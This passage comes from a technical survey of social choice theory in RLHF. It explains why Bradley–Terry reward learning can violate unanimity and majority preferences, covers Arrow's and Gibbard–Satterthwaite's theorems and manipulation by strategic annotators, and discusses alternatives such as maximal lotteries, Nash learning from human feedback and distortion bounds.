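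The paper's alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also uses the list of unanimous pairs. It considers only rankings that some weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. First place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that can come first in such a ranking. The rule then fills second place in the same way from the responses that can follow the first, and so on. On the ballots in the table, this gives the ranking P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R.

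The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if a majority of annotators do, and a winning response stays first if an annotator moves it up.

To apply the rule that provides these guarantees, a developer must know which response the majority prefers in every pair and which pairs are unanimous, but sparse comparisons can only provide an estimate. Applying the rule to $m$ responses may also require solving on the order of $m^2$ linear programs, which are optimization problems with linear constraints. The rule violates separability, which means that two groups of annotators can each produce the same ranking, but pooling their ballots can produce a different one. It also determines only the order of the scores, although policy training depends on the gaps between them as well.

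The method also assumes that a weighted sum can reproduce each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that without this assumption, the rule may have no ranking to return.

### Larger reward models

Training can still fail when the reward is more complex than a weighted sum of features. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the annotators linear but let the reward be a polynomial in the features. For any fixed degree, they find ballots on which training violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Two features and three annotators are enough, provided the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and rising at zero.

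They prove that unanimity also fails for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, given a suitable finite limit on the parameters. They conjecture that it also fails for deeper networks and for transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models.

The number of responses in these constructions grows with the size of the reward model. For polynomials of degree $k$ it is $k(k+1)+2$, which is 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The theorems show that, within the classes studied, no fixed size of model guarantees that unanimity is respected on every set of responses. Because the constructions need more responses as the model grows, the theorems don't rule out a large reward model that respects unanimity on a given small set.

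*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines richer features instead. Let $\bar p$ be the average probability that annotators prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be its average over all pairs that look the same to the reward model. The gap between a reward's loss and the lowest loss possible with full knowledge of $\bar p$ is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

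where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. The left-hand term measures information that the features discard, and the right-hand term measures conflict that the scores fail to fit.

In the paper's example, two-thirds majorities prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the reward model's features can't distinguish the first response from the third, it has to predict 50% for that pair. Features that distinguish all three remove this source of error, but no set of scores can fit the cycle. Matching a two-thirds majority takes a score gap of about 0.69, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle of any three scores add up to zero.

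The paper proves that as features become richer, a lower bound on the discarded information falls and a lower bound on the conflict rises. The result requires each richer set of features to keep every distinction the poorer one made, and the reward's predictions to be no more lopsided than $\tilde p_\phi$.

The paper concludes that the richest features can be worse than an intermediate set, and in its experiments, which include joke ratings and sushi rankings, total loss is often lowest with an intermediate set. But features that preserve every distinction made by a smaller set can also reproduce every reward that set allows, so the best achievable loss cannot rise. If the measured loss rises in an experiment that meets this condition, the cause must be the fitting procedure or a restriction on the scores. It is safer to conclude that richer features expose conflicts but do not resolve them.

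### Better comparison data

Hollender and Kraiczy also ask whether developers can keep the usual loss and change the data. With linear annotators, a comparison depends only on the difference between two feature vectors. Suppose these differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Then training a linear reward satisfies unanimity, even for pairs absent from the data, provided at least two annotators have different directions of preference. The result also requires a loss that is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and rising at zero.

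The proof uses symmetry. With uniform data, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the learned weight vector and the angle between it and the annotator's own vector. If the learned vector contradicted a unanimous preference, one could rotate it closer to every annotator's vector at once and reduce everyone's loss, so it could not have been optimal.

Both conditions on the data matter. If the length of a comparison varies with its direction, the Bradley–Terry loss can violate unanimity again. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling the differences, but covering all directions may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet say how much data would be enough.

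Pairwise majority consistency fails even with uniform data when the loss is strictly convex. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits the conference version of an earlier paper with enforcing both this axiom and unanimity, but the revised version of that paper establishes only unanimity. The earlier paper also argues that the majority axiom may be undesirable here. With two groups of annotators, it would make the learned weights jump from one group's to the other's as the split passed 50%, where a developer might prefer a gradual change.

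### Violations on real ballots

Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and ask when a linear reward can respect all the required preferences. These are the unanimous pairs, plus the majority pairs left after removing enough of them to break any cycles. Each required pair gives a difference vector, which is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. Such a reward exists exactly when no weighted sum of these vectors equals zero, where the weights are nonnegative and not all zero.

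For example, suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and everyone ranks the middle one first. Subtracting each of the other values from the middle one gives +1 and −1. These cancel, so no weight can make both positive and give the middle response the highest score. If there are $d$ features and no special alignment among the feature vectors, this problem never arises with $d+1$ or fewer responses.

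They then measured violations using discussions in which each of five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to 500 questions, with 768 features per statement from a standard text-embedding model. This reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A new method that directly penalizes such reversals cut these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. When they compressed the features to 150 numbers, however, the Bradley–Terry reward reversed 8.34% of unanimous preferences and the new method reversed 9.26%.

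The 2.24% figure for unanimous pairs is more informative about generalization. Even when each statement has its own score, Bradley–Terry training can overrule a majority, as the Borda count does, but it cannot reverse a unanimous preference. The 2.24% must therefore come from the shared weights or from imperfect fitting. Imperfect fitting may explain some of it, because the team limited the size of the weights and stopped the optimizer after at most 100 steps. The team also describes no separate test set, so the rates are weak evidence of how the model would handle new statements.

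These rates could be higher or lower for a production reward model. Developers often train the features along with the final layer, which gives the model more freedom, but it also has to score responses to a vast range of prompts. When only one annotator judges each comparison, as in most of InstructGPT's data, it's impossible to tell whether a preference was unanimous.

Unanimity is also rare in large groups. Halpern and colleagues argue that it is still worth studying because a rule that overrides a unanimous preference ignores the strongest agreement annotators can express. Unanimity may be more common in training on a constitution, where Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. Overriding it there would give the higher reward to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

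A policy can violate an axiom that its reward model satisfies. If everyone prefers one response and it scores 1 point higher, training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7. If the starting model was ten times as likely to write the worse response, the trained model will still write it more often.

A developer could publish the ballots from the table and the loss function, and describe the method as Borda aggregation. Anyone who counted the ballots would find R′ ahead of R, but the reward model trained on them gives R the higher score. Naming the rule and publishing every ballot therefore does not establish that the trained model follows the rule.

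## Impossibility theorems and annotators who vote strategically

The problems described so far belong to particular training methods, and a better method might remove them. Two theorems from social choice theory apply much more widely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

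### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three annotators rank three responses as follows.

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two of three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, and no reward model can match all three majority preferences.

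Arrow asked whether some rule other than majority voting could do better. In his framework, a rule takes a ranking from each of a finite number of people and returns a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
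- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

For the proof, suppose the collective ranking puts A above B whenever all members of some group do and everyone else disagrees. Let the members rank A, B, C in that order, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. Then A ranks above B by assumption, and B ranks above C because everyone agrees, so A must rank above C. The outsiders may rank A and C either way, and by independence the collective order of A and C depends only on how individuals rank those two. The group's shared preference for A over C therefore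 prevails whatever the outsiders prefer. Repeating the argument with other options extends the group's power to every pair.

The group of all voters has this power by unanimity. Now take any group of two or more that has it and split it in two. Let one part vote like annotator 1 in the table, the other part like annotator 2, and everyone outside the group like annotator 3. Both parts prefer B to C, so B ranks above C. If A also ranks above C, the part voting like annotator 1 has prevailed over everyone else, since all the others prefer C to A. If A does not rank above C, then B ranks above A, and the part voting like annotator 2 has prevailed over everyone else. Either way, a smaller group has full power. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person with full power, who is a dictator.

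Reward learning that fits an unconstrained score to each response violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the five-person color example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, red gets a higher reward than blue. If green were not an option, blue would win, even though nobody's preference between red and blue would have changed. Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening this condition as the usual lesson of Arrow's theorem when combining rankings.

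### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow took the ballots as given, while Gibbard and Satterthwaite asked whether voters have reason to fill them in honestly. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ballot, whatever the other voters submit. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if a rule chooses a single winner from any combination of rankings, and at least three options can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. With two options, simple majority vote is strategyproof, since nobody gains by voting for the option they like less.

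One proof builds a collective ranking out of a strategyproof rule and then applies Arrow's theorem. The ranking places A above B if A wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with each voter's order of the two unchanged. Suppose that reordering the other options on one voter's ballot changed the winner from A to B. This voter has the same preference between A and B in both cases, so in one of them they would gain by submitting the other ballot, which a strategyproof rule doesn't allow. The comparison therefore depends only on how voters rank A and B, which is Arrow's independence condition. The ranking also meets his other conditions except non-dictatorship, so there must be a dictator.

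Gibbard later extended the result to rules that choose by lottery. If such a rule is strategyproof and always picks any option that every voter ranks first, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with probabilities fixed in advance and chooses that voter's favorite.

### The argument against universal alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone. The argument uses Arrow's theorem and a related theorem by Amartya Sen, but not the one by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. It runs roughly as follows:

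1. Everyone who gives feedback has a consistent ranking of the model's outputs, and these rankings may take any form.
2. RLHF combines the rankings with some voting rule.
3. A democratic rule should meet Arrow's conditions.
4. By Arrow's theorem, no rule does.
5. Users also have private preferences in which other people should have no say, and a rule should respect these as well as unanimous preferences.
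6. By Sen's theorem, no rule can guarantee this for even two people.

Mishra concludes from the first four steps that no unique voting rule exists for aligning models democratically. He concludes from the last two that universal alignment by RLHF is impossible and that any model trained to achieve it will be misaligned with every user in some respect. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for specific groups of users.

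The third step is the weakest. The Borda count violates independence but treats all voters equally, so it's hard to see why the violation makes it undemocratic. Arrow's theorem does support Mishra's recommendation about disclosure, because if every rule has some defect, two companies can collect the same ballots, choose different defensible rules and end up with different models.

Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem doesn't work. One person ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and another ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets the second person's preferences decide that 2 beats 3 and that 3 beats 1. But the ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both decisions and the only preference the two people share, 3 over 1.

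Sen's own example does produce a conflict. A prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, then nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the ranking forms a cycle.

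### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, whereas a language model needs a distribution over responses. On the three cyclic ballots, a model could produce each response a third of the time, which treats the annotators alike. *Jackpot!* cites a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only randomized voting rules that satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions. But with a randomized rule, people who ask the same question can get different answers, and on these ballots each annotator gets their last choice a third of the time. Randomizing doesn't generally prevent manipulation either, since Gibbard's result for lotteries leaves only random dictatorship if voters may have any preferences.

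Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to measure how strongly people feel. The voting rules Arrow studied use only the order of each person's preferences, because he thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. If a developer knew how much each person valued each response on a common scale, ranking the responses by total value would meet natural versions of all five conditions. Pairwise comparisons don't generally supply those values. A developer could fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator, but the size of the scores would reflect how consistently the person chooses, which isn't the same as how much they care. Rescaling everyone's values to run from 0 to 1 would violate independence again, because adding a response that someone hates would change their rescaled values for the other responses.

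Preferences may also have enough structure to rule out cycles. Suppose the responses lie on a line from blunt to gentle, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed that, with an odd number of voters, majority contests then give a consistent ranking with the median voter's favorite first. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's three ballots don't fit this pattern. When preferences are single-peaked, the middle of three responses can't be anyone's last choice, but A, B and C are each the last choice of one annotator. A developer who assumes single-peaked preferences gives up unrestricted domain. The assumption is plausible for a single quality such as bluntness, but responses differ in many ways at once, and with two or more dimensions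 cycles can return.

Finally, a model can give different people different answers. A user who wants blunt medical advice doesn't need to outvote one who wants it gentle. Letting each user decide about their own answers also weakens the argument from Sen's theorem, but the developer then has to ignore some preferences about what the model tells other people, even preferences that everyone shares. Personal answers don't help when one person's answer affects someone else, as with instructions for making a weapon.

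### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a reward model can give the higher score to the response a majority prefers in every pair. They do not assume the Bradley–Terry model. If there are no ties, such a reward model exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking for those is enough.

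With three responses there are six possible rankings. When Liu and colleagues chose the share of the population holding each ranking at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. The risk grows quickly with the number of responses. For $m \ge 3$ annotators who each rank $n$ responses at random, they prove that

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

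A simple calculation for three annotators shows why. Of the 216 possible sets of ballots on three responses, 12 are cyclic, or 5.6%. Thirty responses contain ten separate trios, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses it is more than 99%. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes the result as one about a growing pool of annotators, but it is the number of responses that grows.)

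Few people rank responses completely at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches 1, with constants that now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators. With $n$ responses and $m$ annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as $n^{1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$. For three annotators this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely.

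The theorem's cycles come from asking a small panel about a great many responses, some almost equally good. In the Luce model, an annotator prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of response $i$. This is the Bradley–Terry model in another notation, so majorities in the whole population follow the weights and never form a cycle. If the weights differ, asking enough people about a fixed set of responses makes the cycles disappear. Cycles caused by lasting disagreements between groups, like those between the three annotators above, would remain however many people were asked, and the theorem doesn't show how common those are. One cycle among 300 responses need not matter much, since a reward model may still agree with most majorities.

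Evidence of cycles in real preferences is limited. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* measures how badly a single score fits people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, but a poor fit doesn't require a cycle, as the 51-to-49 ballots show. To count cycles directly, researchers need many people to judge the same three responses, and most preference datasets weren't collected that way.

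### How false ballots shift a reward

In the earlier color example, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Blue's supporters can help it overtake red by claiming to prefer green to red, which lowers red's average win rate. The table shows the fitted rewards and the output of a model that started with the three colors equally likely. Each cell lists the values for red, blue and green, in that order.

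| Ballots of blue's three supporters | Fitted rewards | Output at β = 1 | Output at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1.55, 1.24, 0 | 51%, 38%, 11% | 82%, 18%, under 0.1% |
| One ranks green above red | 0.85, 0.85, 0 | 41%, 41%, 18% | 49.6%, 49.6%, 0.7% |
| Two rank green above red | 0.27, 0.54, 0 | 33%, 43%, 25% | 19%, 76%, 5% |

One false ballot ties blue with red, and a second puts blue ahead. In a pool of 100 people with the same split of opinion, 21 of blue's 60 supporters would have to lie to put blue ahead. They would only have to choose green whenever it is paired with red, and could answer every comparison involving blue truthfully.

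Whether this lie helps blue's supporters depends on how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose they value blue at 1, red at 0.5 and green at 0. At β = 5, two false ballots raise the output's average value to each supporter from 0.59 to 0.85. At β = 1, the same ballots lower it from 0.63 to 0.59, because the supporters get more green, which they like least.

When a method accounts for strength of preference, annotators can gain by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two responses. One annotator cares only about the first of two features and the other only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Response *a* has features (½, ½) and response *b* has (¾, 0). The total value is 1 for *a* and ¾ for *b*, so a method that maximizes the total chooses *a*, which is worth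 ½ to the first annotator. If that annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, the reported total for *a* drops to ½ and the method chooses *b*, which is worth ¾ to them. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied annotator.

In their worst case, a single strategic annotator claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which leads the method to choose a response that is nearly worthless to everyone. This case is extreme because the false report has to be about as strong as everyone else's preferences combined. Limiting each person's influence would block it, but milder manipulation would still be possible.

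These results concern incentives and don't document any annotator lying. Contractors paid to label responses may care little about what the model says afterwards. If a developer invited the public to vote, an advocacy group would care more.

### Strategyproof training and its price

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable total value, where $k$ is the number of annotators. They turn an election into a training problem and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves dictatorship as essentially the only strategyproof method. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. A dictator's favorite has a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice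 has nearly 100. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help, because every favorite is equally bad for the other 99 people.

To do better, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs method restricts the problem by assuming that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It computes maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs) of each annotator's weights separately, with a range of plausible values around each estimate. It then takes the median weight for each feature across annotators. Because the estimates are uncertain, many medians are possible, and the method picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

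Using the median limits what annotators can achieve by exaggerating. If three annotators give a feature weights of −1, 0.5 and 2, both the mean and the median are 0.5. If the first annotator reports −20 instead, the mean falls to about −5.8 but the median stays at 0.5. That annotator can move the median only by reporting a weight above 0.5, which moves it further from the −1 they want.

This reasoning applies to each feature separately, so it requires a policy that can raise or lower any feature without affecting the rest. If features come bundled, annotators can again gain by lying. Take responses *a* and *b* from the earlier example and three annotators with weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.6). The medians are 1 and 0.6, which favor *a*. If the first annotator reports 2 instead of 1 for the first feature, that feature's median rises to 1.5 and *b* wins, as that annotator wanted. Real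 responses often bundle features. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

With the assumption in place, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ can gain no more from lying than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of comparisons per annotator, and $C$ a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ is smaller when the annotator's comparisons cover the range of possible policies well. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. If the method estimated the reported weights without error, an annotator would never gain by lying, so the remaining incentive to lie comes only from estimation error.

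For honest annotators, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss in average value, compared with the best policy, by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The right-hand term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of annotators. Doubling the pool therefore takes about four times as many comparisons from each person to keep this term from rising.

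The left-hand term is the loss from using the median instead of the mean, and it is supposed to vanish as the pool grows. The proof assumes that the median of a large sample settles near the mean, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. In the earlier college chatbot example, mentioning the Pell Grant brings a mean gain of 1.2 units but a median loss of 1 unit, however many people take part, so the method would leave the grant out. The paper reports no experiments, so the typical loss from using the median in practice is unknown.

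There are simpler strategyproof rules. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses, and also assumes rewards that are weighted sums. Under one of its rules, people vote on each choice, and the model's probability of picking a response never falls as that response gets more votes. Nobody gains by lying, because only the direction of each vote counts. In a special case called random dictatorship, the model makes each choice as a randomly drawn person would. A single model can reproduce the average effects of this lottery, exactly or as closely as desired.

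The paper proves that the loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit in the worst case, which arises when a few people feel strongly and most others lean slightly the other way. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would mention the grant only 20% of the time and so achieve a fifth of the possible average gain. The loss was more limited on four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, where preferences were less lopsided.

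Standard RLHF is strategyproof in the same setting if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of choices they labeled. The deployed model must also pick each response with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, without sharpening. The color example fits this pattern, since lying helped at β = 5 but not at β = 1. Developers who train hard towards high scores lose this protection.

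### Publishing the rule and the ballots

Mishra wants developers to publish their voting rules, and an auditor would also need the ballots. Disclosing either makes manipulation easier to plan. Anyone who knew the rule and the expected ballots in the color example could calculate that blue needs 21 false ballots out of 100. Releasing the ballots only after training would hide them for one round, but they would still be a good guide to the next round. If the ballots carry names, an organization could also check that its members voted as instructed, which is one reason elections use secret ballots.

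Publication makes manipulation easier to detect as well. An auditor could look for groups of accounts that suddenly start to prefer green to red, or for people whose votes contradict their answers elsewhere. But some people sincerely rank blue first, green second and red last, and a false ballot with that ranking is identical to theirs. Even after confirming that the developer counted the ballots as submitted, an auditor usually can't tell whether the voters were sincere.

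## Rules proposed in place of the standard one

Some of the rules researchers propose to replace the Borda count still use only the order of people's preferences. Others try to account for how strongly people feel, which pairwise comparisons record badly or not at all.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a random choice among responses that no other random choice beats by majority on average. To make this exact, let the margin of one response over another be

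$$M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y),$$

so a 51-to-49 win is a margin of 0.02. A lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every lottery $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big] \ge 0.$$

The maximal lottery is the solution of a game in which two players each secretly pick a response, and the loser gives the winner points equal to the margin between the two responses. Because one player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options, John von Neumann's 1928 theorem on zero-sum games guarantees that some way of randomizing never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. A linear program can find this strategy for a fixed list of responses.

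Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Each response loses to another, so a player who always picks the same one will lose. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the player picks A, B and C. The player's average margin is $-0.2b + 0.1c$ against an opponent who always plays A, $0.2a - 0.4c$ against B, and $0.4b - 0.1a$ against C. All three averages are zero when $a = 4b$ and $c = 2b$, which gives A 57%, B 14% and C 29%. A gets the highest probability because C, the only response that beats it, loses heavily to B. In the earlier cycle with three annotators, the margins are equal, so each response gets a third.

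On the 51-to-49 ballots, A has a margin of 0.02 over both B and C, so always choosing A beats any lottery that sometimes picks B or C. The maximal lottery therefore picks A with certainty, although 49 people like A least. Despite its name, a maximal lottery randomizes only when majorities tie or form a cycle, so it doesn't give a minority a share of the output in proportion to its size. If two of A's supporters switched sides, B would win with certainty instead. The Borda count picks B in both cases.

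Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't disturb the lottery, which is an advantage over the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues warn that this protection does not extend to near-copies, however close.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt and solve the game directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead let whole policies play it. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. A preference model can represent a cycle, because it doesn't assign scores. With enough data, its prediction for a pair also doesn't depend on which other responses happened to be in the sample, as a reward does. The training target is

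$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. The policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against any other. When two copies of it play each other, neither can gain by changing, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that $\pi^*$ is the maximal lottery, provided that annotators who are indifferent choose at random.

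Training uses self-play. The model writes one response, an opponent derived from the same model writes another, and the preference model's prediction serves as the reward. Cycles make this awkward, because a model that keeps learning to beat its current self can chase its own tail, from A to C to B and back to A. The average of all the versions along the way does settle down, but storing many copies of a large language model takes too much memory. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent that blends the current policy with the starting model:

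$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{\alpha\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the weight of a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the policy can store a separate probability for every response and the step size shrinks on a set schedule, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalized game. After $T$ steps, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This bound takes longer to become small when the penalty is lighter. With $\tau = 0.01$, it stays above 1 for about 80,000 steps.

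Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects a divided population better than a reward does. In their example, three types of people produce a cycle among three responses. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium produces the responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. Reward learning without a penalty produces a single response, and switches to a different one if the smallest type becomes slightly larger than the others. The equilibrium changes gradually, but only because the preferences form a cycle. On the 51-to-49 ballots, which have no cycle, the equilibrium jumps when two people change their minds.

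The experiments so far are modest. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the results. The best Nash-MD model beat a standard RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. Plain self-play won 48.9%, and a model trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8%. The researchers did not tune the methods and say they weren't trying to show that one is superior. The test also used a single judge, so it couldn't show how the methods handle disagreement.

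*Jackpot!* tests disagreement directly, on a very small problem. The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was fine-tuned on 2,048 simulated comparisons to name a favorite color. On the five-person ballots from earlier, standard training made the model answer red almost every time, while a self-play method made it answer blue, the majority's favorite. With green removed from the ballots, both methods gave blue. On a three-way cycle, self-play produced each color about a third of the time, while standard training settled on green, which nothing in the ballots favored. The theory holds up when the whole answer is one of three words. A preference model for long answers has to generalize from sparse data using shared parameters, and it could mispredict a pair on which everyone agrees, just as a reward model can.

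Later work has focused on making self-play stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple self-play method converges, but in the proof it also identifies a possible limit on the method's stability. To address this, the paper proposes keeping each round of updates close to the previous policy, and it applies this approach to large language models.

### Harsanyi's case for adding up

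A maximal lottery ignores how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would never mention the grant, no matter how much the low-income 20% of users needed it.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up strengths of preference. It concerns choices among gambles with known probabilities, and it has three premises:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of some utility function $u_i$ over the possible outcomes.
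- The collective ranking also follows the expected value of some utility function $W$.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the collective ranking.

It follows that $W$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$W(y) = c + \sum_i w_i\,u_i(y).$$

By the third premise, the collective value of a gamble depends only on its value to each individual. A coin toss between two gambles has a value to each person halfway between the values of the two gambles, and by the second premise the same is true for the collective. A function that preserves every such mixture must be linear. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums.

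Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. If two people want the same indivisible good equally, a weighted sum with equal weights gives the same score to tossing a coin for it and handing it to one of them. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is fairer. Someone who agrees with Diamond has a reason to want random output on a cyclic set of ballots, but a Harsanyi-style collective never does better by randomizing than by picking its best option.

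The theorem establishes that some weights exist but does not determine their values. A person's choices among gambles do not determine the zero or the unit of their utility function, and multiplying one person's utilities by ten while dividing their weight by ten does not change the collective ranking. Somebody therefore still has to decide how one person's gain compares with another's.

The 51-to-49 ballots show how much depends on this. Both sets of values below fit those ballots exactly.

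| Case | Who | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong majority | 51 annotators | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| | 49 annotators | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| | Average | **0.56** | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Mild majority | 51 annotators | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| | 49 annotators | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| | Average | 0.51 | **0.95** | 0.25 |

On average, A is more than twice as good as B with a strong majority, but B is nearly twice as good as A with a mild one. The ballots are the same in both cases. The choice of scale can also reverse the answer. If we stretch everyone's values in the strong-majority case to run from 0 to 1, B wins by 0.59 to 0.51.

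### How much welfare a rule can lose

Since order alone can't identify the best response, one can ask how bad the choice might be. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average value and the average value the rule delivers:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(f)}.$$

A distortion of 3 means that the rule always delivers at least a third of what was possible.

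If people always choose the response they prefer, distortion is severe. Even randomized rules do worse as the number of options grows, and the Borda count's distortion is infinite. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain much better guarantees by assuming that annotators are inconsistent in an informative way. Each annotator values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two of them with probability

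$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big),$$

where $\eta$ measures how sharply people choose. With $\eta = 5$, a person who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the values are 0.1 and 0, they pick it 62% of the time. Near-indifferent people choose almost at random, so their votes tend to cancel, and win rates carry some information about strength.

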